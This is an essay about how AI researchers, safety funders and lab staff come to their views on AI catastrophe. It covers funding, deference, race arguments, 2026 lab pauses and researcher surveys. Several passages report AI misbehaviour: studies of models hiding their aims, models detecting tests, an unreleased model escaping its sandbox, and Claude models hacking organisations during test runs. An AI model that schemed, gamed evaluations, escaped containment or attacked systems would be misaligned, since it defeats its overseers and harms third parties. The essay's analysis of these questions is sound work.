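This imbalance can arise without any dishonesty. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to spend years on the question, whereas someone who thinks the danger is imaginary usually works on something else. The few who do criticize the idea often have another motive, such as anger at the community, political hostility or enjoyment of mocking it, and this tends to make their criticism careless. If Mira reads a polished case for catastrophe and then a sneering reply, she may decide that no good reply exists. But careful critics would be scarce whether or not the danger was real, so the poor quality of the criticism is weak evidence that it is real. The imbalance doesn't show that the community is wrong either,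 since people who feared for the ozone layer were also more motivated than those who didn't, and their fears were correct.

This excuse for weak criticism is less convincing than it used to be. Regulation could now cost AI companies a lot of money, so they have a reason to pay for good counterarguments, as oil companies paid people to dispute climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, have also published detailed criticism of the case for catastrophe, which Mira can judge on its merits.

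Some of the community's funders have also paid for criticism, by holding prize competitions for essays that challenge their views on AI. This is to their credit, and few industries do the same. But a critic can spend months on an essay and win nothing, while someone who accepts those views can earn a salary for developing them. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community. The competitions can also bring in criticism, though a sceptic who enters several may end up joining the community.

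### Trust and deference

Mira can't check every step of the argument herself, so she has to rely on other people's judgement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that Ahmed and colleagues noted how heavily the community depends on trust and reputation. It is often sensible to defer to someone who has studied a question for longer. But if ten colleagues all defer to the same senior researcher, their agreement doesn't represent ten independent judgements.

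Some members think the community defers too much to its own accepted views. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* objects to effective altruists' usual views on questions such as how much peer review helps, how much experience matters and whether their forum is a good place to seek the truth. Its author does technical safety research and puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, so this criticism comes from someone who shares the community's concern about AI.

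Social pressure in the community doesn't always push people towards alarm. Loyalty can also lead people to protect AI companies from criticism, even when they fear what those companies are building. *What just happened?* describes how its author reread an old post and discovered they had once voted strongly against it, probably because they feared the community would alienate OpenAI. The author was horrified to have been so "sycophantic".

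Deference can also affect which research gets done. Many newcomers have recently gone into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work in the area. Even if senior people started the trend, other senior people were free to criticise it.

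A more serious worry is that shared expectations influence how researchers interpret their results. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims. They note that most of these studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and may therefore read too much into odd behaviour. They compare the field with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted apes to talk were too easily convinced that they did. These critics want stricter experiments because they take scheming seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes, as a general remedy, that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders don't have to take their word for the results.

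### Who pays

Much of the community's money comes from a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism. Perhaps the best known is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Transformer reports has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The same donors fund much of the training for newcomers, including MATS. US government research agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so many organisations have few other sources of funding. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism, so its funding doesn't keep every recipient from speaking critically.

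A funder can influence what a field believes without telling anyone what to conclude. If it prefers applicants who take the danger from AI seriously, more people with that view can afford to stay in the field, train students and publish. Applicants who notice this preference may also stress the danger in their proposals. Other recipients take little notice of a funder's views. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors thought of money from the FTX Future Fund as just another grant and used it to take a semester off teaching.

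She was more critical of the lack of disclosure. Medical journals expect authors to say who paid for their research, but she and her colleagues saw people on the forums suggest that others leave out or play down a project's connection with effective altruism. A politician who hears the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and a training programme may count three independent opinions without realising that one donor supports all three.

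Personal ties make it harder still to tell which opinions are independent. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it evaluates, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area also have close friends or partners at other safety organisations or AI companies. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought everyone handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. That is plausible, but people acting in good faith can still find it hard to conclude that their friends' work is not worth doing.

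Money does not explain well how the community's earliest members came to their beliefs. When only a few dozen people worked on the problem full time, there were hardly any salaries, and Krueger says most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Those who joined then probably gave up income or standing to do so. They may have gained a sense of importance or the company of people they admired, and people can find a belief harder to abandon after making sacrifices for it.

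### Converts from outside

A few of the best-known people now warning of catastrophe never took a path like Mira's. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, were eminent in mainstream machine learning long before they began giving such warnings. Neither needed a fellowship, a grant from effective altruists or a good reputation on LessWrong. They also had the technical knowledge to spot a basic mistake in the argument, so their agreement is some evidence that there isn't one.

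Their warnings shouldn't be counted as two independent discoveries of the danger, because the main arguments had circulated for years before they spoke out, and they may have been persuaded by the same reasoning that Mira met in her reading group. Famous converts are also a selected sample, since a pioneer who becomes frightened of his own invention makes headlines around the world, while one who considers the same arguments and goes back to work usually doesn't. LeCun, who has debated the subject in public for years and remains unworried, is an exception.

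## How do people who build AI come to their views on its dangers, and what keeps them there?

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Many people who share his fear still work at AI companies, and a few founded one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, but he was not resigning himself. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

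People in Hubinger's position give some of their reasons for staying, such as the belief that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. Outsiders suggest other reasons, such as money and habit, which are harder to check.

### Who joins, and what pay does

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the founders of AI companies are people who found a way to convince themselves that building superintelligence would be fine. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they say nearly all of these founders had already heard the case against it, which they know because they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. They also recall that in 2015, most people just looked puzzled when someone said that superintelligence would destroy the world and that this was unacceptable. Anyone seeking backing for a company therefore had a reason to sound more cheerful.

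Hiring sorts people further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If he is right, Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI and believe that a careful company can make it safer. People who worry but don't believe this would go elsewhere. This fits Coxon's resignation thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

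This evidence is weak because Amodei was describing his own recruits and Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. People may also have picked up their colleagues' views after they arrived. A company could check this by surveying recruits on their first day and again later.

Pay gives people a reason to stay, whatever they believe. Anthropic's employees must work there for six months before they own any of their stock, and Coxon left two months before that. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still holds stock in OpenAI.

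The idea that owning stock changes what people believe is mostly conjecture. Yudkowsky and Soares mention salaries of six or seven figures, but they think purely financial explanations are overdone. Hubinger works for a company that pays its staff partly in stock, yet he announced that it had no plan. Money may influence what people do about the danger more than how large they think it is, because an employee can believe there is a 10% risk of extinction and still find reasons not to resign. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 would allow a test similar to Ziva Kunda's caffeine experiment. A researcher could compare employees who own a lot of stock with colleagues in similar jobs who joined too late to get much.

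### Working with systems that mostly behave

Yudkowsky and Soares use anaesthesia to show how a profession can get used to risk. For more than two decades, anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. Deaths were rare enough that each one seemed like bad luck, so anaesthetists did not treat the rate as a problem. In the 1980s the profession adopted simple monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold.

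The same could easily happen with AI, because serious misbehaviour is rare in any one person's experience. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such incidents. Someone who read a hundred of those runs every working day would need more than five years to read them all. An engineer who judged Claude by her own daily use would probably never see such an incident.

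For Coxon, however, familiarity had the opposite effect. He told Mills that models now detect when they are being tested, and that what was once science fiction is "just a daily fact" of the work. The effect may depend on the job, since people who study strange model behaviour see far more of it than people who use a model to write code. Nobody seems to have measured whether employees become calmer the longer they work with these systems, so habituation remains a plausible guess based on other professions.

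### "Someone else will build it"

Developers certainly use this argument, and it is older than their companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Ten years later Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave much the same explanation for his own AI company. He said it was happening whether he took part or not, so he could be "a spectator or a participant".

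Today the feared rival is often China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this argument is an excuse, since nobody gave China as the reason when OpenAI began. They are right that China came later, but Altman's email had already made the same argument about Google. Motivated reasoning could explain why the conclusion is always to build even when the feared rival changes, but so could a real change in the competition.

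A simple example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that if a careful company stays out, its rivals will build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the company joins in, it has an even chance of getting there first, and its greater care would cut the risk to 10%. The overall risk falls to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%,

so the company should join. But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the company has made things worse. It does more good than harm only if the extra competition raises the risks by less than a third.

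Amodei would add the effect of a "Race to the Top" to this calculation. He believes other companies copy good safety practices because they don't want to lose staff and customers. If copying cut the rivals' risk from 20% to 15%, the overall risk would be 12.5% before allowing for haste, and the company could raise the risks by up to 60% before it did net harm. He admits there is a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the field. His main evidence is that rivals take an interest in a practice after a few recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. That is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the answer, and nobody knows how much each new company has sped up the others.

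A company that makes this argument also assumes that it is more careful than its rivals, which can be true of at most one company. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and a group of OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic. Each group added a competitor to the race it was worried about. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing on. He thinks anyone who accepts the race as inevitable needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better path. He also thinks the Hugging Face break-in made a pacing agreement between American companies more feasible.

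### Does safety research need the most advanced models?

Many safety researchers say they work at a frontier company because that is where the important models are. Amodei makes this argument most fully. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria", but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

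He has a point, because researchers could not have learned how hundreds of agents behave together from models that could barely complete one task. But this shows only that safety researchers need access to advanced models, which they can have without working for the company that builds them. Amodei himself now wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. The argument also doesn't justify building more powerful models before researchers understand the current ones.

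Amodei eventually followed the argument to an inconvenient conclusion, which counts in his favour. If he had needed only an excuse to keep building, he could have gone on saying that better models would teach researchers more. Instead, he wrote in September 2026 that companies must slow down and use the time to study the models they have, although by then Anthropic had more to gain from a slower race.

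### Developers' replies to Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how executives might not fully believe their own warnings by distinguishing between what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they expect to happen. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. They argue that someone who really expected the world to end would show some grief or horror.

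Yudkowsky and Soares also list brilliant people who misjudged dangers to themselves. Thomas Midgley, for instance, poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. These cases prove that such misjudgments happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose them because they ended badly, so they can't show how common the misjudgments are. A few researchers' willingness to build AI is not puzzling, because they question whether the outcome others fear would be bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AI replaced humanity.

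Hubinger and Coxon disagree with the claim that the fear is only talk. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon says that executives and senior researchers tend to tone down their fears for the press and express them more freely in private. But he also said of OpenAI that many people had not taken the risks to heart, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares suspected.

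Amodei has answered the complaint that no engineer would open a bridge with a 10% to 25% chance of collapse, though without naming the two people who made it. He thinks it is a mistake to picture AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build the technology. But bridge engineers can also reduce their risks, and the public expects them to do so before the bridge opens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also cares a great deal about the benefits of AI, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

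Amodei has his own psychological explanation for people more alarmed than he is. In a January 2026 essay, he warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that parts of this were a straw man and that the label served to lower the status of anyone considered too worried. Calling an opponent religious, like calling him greedy, doesn't show whose estimate of the risk is closer to the truth.

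### Is the talk of doom marketing?

Some critics offer a simpler explanation, that AI companies warn of doom to sell AI. In their view, the warnings make the product sound powerful, and might frighten governments into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. If this were the main reason for the warnings, we would expect them to start once companies had something to sell, and to stop in private. We would also expect other companies that sell AI to join in, and all of them to welcome regulation.

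The warnings came long before the products. Altman warned about superhuman AI in February 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. But an early warning can still be a way to raise money. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that talk of the end of the world could, in 2015, bring in tens of millions of dollars from funders who believed in it more sincerely than the speakers did.

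The emails from Musk's lawsuit give limited evidence about whether OpenAI's founders sincerely held the fears they expressed. Altman's message of May 2015 was private, but he was writing to a rich man with a known fear of AI, so it could also have been a pitch. A 2017 message from two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, is harder to explain as a pitch. They told Musk that his proposed terms could give him absolute control over human-level AI, and that OpenAI existed to prevent that kind of dictatorship. Musk was one of their main funders, so offending him was risky. However, they were worried about a human dictator, which is different from worrying that AI will kill everyone.

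Most large technology companies have never used warnings of AI catastrophe to sell anything. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably profited more from AI than any other, compared the technology to a microwave oven. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed a public statement that year about the risk of extinction. A start-up might still gain from warnings that would only unsettle an established firm's customers, but if fear of extinction sold AI, Nvidia would have had good reason to encourage it.

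The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Companies that had been spreading fear to get regulation would have been more welcoming. But OpenAI's opposition to one of the first serious attempts to make companies take precautions also doesn't fit well with the view that its leaders were deeply afraid.

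As the companies grew, their leaders at first sounded calmer. In late 2023 Altman was saying "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct", and in 2024 Amodei published a long essay about the benefits AI could bring. If the companies had been using fear to sell their products, their leaders would have sounded more alarmed as the companies grew. Altman may have changed his mind after seeing how well the models behaved, or he may have needed to reassure investors and regulators.

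Marketing therefore fails as a general explanation of the warnings, though some executives may well have adapted their tone to their audience. That weaker claim is hard to refute because it fits both alarmed and calm statements. Another version of the criticism concerns the warnings' effect. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* reports that at a large AI conference in 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and not problems such as chatbot addiction. She may be right that the warnings crowd out such problems, and this could happen even if every warning was sincere.

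### What people did in 2026

Actions are better evidence of belief than words if people without the belief would not have taken them. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to fear catastrophe or to fear only lawsuits, and the company then delays a model. If a company that feared catastrophe would delay 60% of the time and one that feared only lawsuits would delay 40% of the time, the observer should raise her confidence that this company fears catastrophe from 50% to 60%. Even an expensive delay can therefore be weak evidence that a company fears catastrophe if the company had other good reasons to delay.

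| 2026 | Action | Cost to those who took it | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Some criticism | Freedom to keep up with rivals |
| July | Staff at several companies call for a slowdown | Possible trouble at work, less valuable stock | More time for safety work |
| August and September | OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | Lost time and a delayed product | Fewer incidents to answer for |
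| September | Coxon resigns | Unvested stock and his career in the industry | Public attention |
| September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Rivals would slow down while Anthropic led |
| November | Anthropic delays its next large training run | At least six weeks | A reputation for caution |

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) describes the signatories as top staffers from the biggest AI and technology companies. They asked for a slowdown even though it could make their stock less valuable. But some may have signed because of an information cascade.

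OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model its researchers had raised safety concerns about. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. That is probably true, but any company whose agents had just broken into someone else's computers would have had reason to stop, even if its managers dismissed the risk of extinction.

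Coxon gave up more than anyone else in the table, relative to what he had, so it is hard to accuse him of exaggerating for profit, though he did become famous, with over 115 million views of his post. His sacrifice isn't evidence of whether he is right about the danger. Hubinger's reply may be better evidence against the marketing theory. Warning that a product might kill everyone could conceivably be a boast, but few companies preparing to sell shares would want a senior researcher to add that they don't know how to prevent it.

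The most disputed case is Amodei's September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applies to everyone helps whoever is in front, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Most of his plan would therefore have required little sacrifice from Anthropic. The company committed itself to only one step, accepting embedded evaluators who could report embarrassing incidents, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. His promise gives some support to Amodei's Race to the Top, though it is one case and followed a summer of scandals.

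Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. So the companies in front favoured a slowdown and one that was behind did not, as one would expect from their interests alone. Musk is a partial exception, because his company xAI was also behind and he posted that Amodei was right. But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Endorsing a slowdown also carried little risk for the companies, because governments did not take up the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how President Trump refused to slow down and China dismissed the call as a "Cold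 War playbook".

Employees and managers also disagreed with each other. In November more than two dozen sources told Axios that researchers and executives at the leading companies were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, which relays the report, describes worried workers and managers who wanted to protect their company's place in the race. Responsibility for revenue may make managers less cautious. Companies may also promote people who were less worried to begin with.

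Anthropic's decision to delay training its next frontier model, announced on 30 November, is harder to attribute to self-interest. The company had completed its $81 billion share sale eleven days earlier, so the announcement could not have been meant to attract buyers for it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and began transferring more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

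But the sacrifice was limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had released two new models three weeks before the announcement. It will try waiting 14 days before it uses a more capable new model to help develop the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

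OpenAI sacrificed less in its announcement on the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and said OpenAI would rather never build it than give up human control. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

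Anthropic's dropped pledge and its later delay fit a single rule, though they seem to contradict each other. Under the policy it adopted in February, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. By November it was widely seen as the leader, so it could wait with less risk of falling behind. A company that sincerely feared a careless rival would behave this way, and so would one that cared only about staying ahead. We could tell which kind Anthropic is only by seeing what it does when waiting would mean losing its lead. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January, and that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The promise to stop would be easier to judge if he said in advance what evidence would convince him.

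## What do surveys of AI researchers show about who believes what?

People who resign from AI companies or sign open letters make the news, but they are a small part of the research profession. Surveys are the best evidence of what the rest believe. Three surveys seem at first to disagree about how much AI researchers fear catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive and asked what worried them most about AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times, asking for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).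 Field asked a much smaller group what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it.

| Survey | When | Invited | Response rate | People analysed | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 7.6% | 4,260 | About 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | October 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | Median probability of extinction or similar: 5% |
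| AI Impacts, 2024 round | December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | Median probability of extinction or similar: 10% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 | About 10% | 111 | Beliefs form a "tool" view and an "agent" view |

### Why 3% and 51% can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories and found that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative dangers. Yet in the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, 51% of researchers put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

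These results are compatible, because one question is about which danger worries researchers most and the other is about how likely a particular danger is. Suppose a researcher is sure that people will use AI to spread lies, and puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%. If asked for her greatest worry, she may well say misuse, because she can already see it happening. If every researcher answered this way, nobody in the UCL survey would have named existential risk, and everyone in the AI Impacts survey would have given it 10%.

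The UCL percentages are also low for every worry. Only 10.6% of researchers named malicious use, the most common one, and those who didn't name it probably don't think it's harmless.

AI Impacts' respondents gave alarming probabilities, but more of them were concerned about misuse than about loss of control. According to Portfolio, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. A panel of 272 experts run from MIT similarly judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to do catastrophic harm by 2030, but when they picked their top three concerns, even the most popular choice got only 26.8% (IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). Their "catastrophe" could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

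The 3% also depends on how finely O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. Combining all three would give up to 8.4%, nearly as much as misinformation. But one could combine other categories too. For example, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

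The UCL result is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. It doesn't show that they think extinction is very unlikely, and the AI Impacts result suggests that many of them don't think so. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts asked about extinction partly because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Giving a 10% estimate also doesn't commit a researcher to a particular policy. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but only about 40% wanted to slow the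 most advanced systems. Most still saw the greatest dangers in how people use AI (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). The poll was too small, and its questions too different from those in earlier surveys, to show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly gives respondents different versions of its main question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% both for the general version, about AI causing extinction or something similar, and for a version limited to the next hundred years. The median was 10% for a third version, about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome overall. The extra detail probably raised the estimates by making the danger easier to imagine.

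Across these questions, 41% to 51% of people gave at least 10%. IFLScience reports that the share was 38% when AI Impacts instead asked how good or bad human-level AI would be and offered "extremely bad" as one of the outcomes.

Wording affects forecasts of the technology even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098, even though occupations are presumably made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and say they do not know why. The form of the question also mattered in 2023. People asked to name the year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

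So the median of 5% or 10% is only a rough indication of what researchers think, and it exaggerates change. Between 2023 and 2024 the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so probably few answer 7% or 8%. Once slightly more than half the group says 10% or higher, the median jumps from 5% to 10%, even if only a few people have changed their minds.

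Some critics object to asking for probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues think it treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future and hides how uncertain and diverse they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise objects that the framing is not neutral. AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. It accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that every AI policy relies on some guess about the future, and that it is better to know what researchers guess.

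AI Impacts has the stronger argument, as long as nobody treats the answers as measurements. Open questions also frame the answers people give. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for "one thing", so they learned nothing about anyone's second worry and could have missed that a respondent thought extinction was 20% likely.

Undefined terms also make survey results hard to interpret. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither, but O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately didn't define AGI. They also cite a survey of 475 members of an AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, 27% agreed that existing methods could produce it. A researcher can consistently believe that AGI is inevitable and that it will require new ideas. The 51% figure doesn't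 support AI companies' timetables for AGI, which O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask about.

### People who didn't reply

About nine in ten people invited to each of these surveys did not respond. AI Impacts gives the UCL survey's response rate as only 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%. Both figures are correct, but O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts counts only the people whose answers were analysed, after O'Donovan and colleagues dropped a fifth of the completed surveys. Counted the stricter way, AI Impacts' own response rate for 2024 falls from 10% to 8%.

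A low response rate doesn't necessarily distort a survey's results, but it can distort them a lot. If a tenth of researchers reply and 51% of those give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the true share among all researchers could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%. The likelihood of a large error depends on why people reply. For the true share to be 30%, researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance would have to be about 2.4 times as likely to reply as the others.

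Self-selection on that scale does happen when people know the topic in advance. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The audience answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing in a number, but neither difference seems likely to explain most of the gap.

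AI Impacts did more than most to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who replied. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. Among those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few people quit when extinction came up. Women were less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation would make the survey understate researchers' concern. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and report no comparison with people who didn't reply, though they acknowledge that their sample is probably not representative.

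AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have replied because they were worried about extinction. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as the whole sample's.

This is a strong reply to the charge that alarmed researchers produced the result. But some of the people who answer 5%, yet can hardly remember thinking about AI catastrophe, may mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". They might have said 1% or 0.1% if those numbers had come to mind first. Such credences probably have little resilience, and combining thousands of them does not produce a careful estimate. AI Impacts also presents its results as rough guesses.

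Selection also happens before any survey, when people choose what to study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Surveys of published AI authors miss people who expected little from AI and chose another subject.

### Does learning about AI safety make people more worried?

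Field found that his respondents' beliefs tended to follow two patterns. In the first, respondents believed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, respondents believed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

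These are patterns among statements, and many individuals don't fit neatly into either. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. That is a sensible position for someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than activists claim.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. He asked about ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being shut down. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with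 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

A researcher who has always assumed that an off switch would be enough might become more worried after reading an argument that a capable system would resist it. But worry would also correlate with familiarity with these arguments if no one had ever changed their mind. People who are already frightened of AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the idea silly, so they would end up knowing more of the vocabulary.

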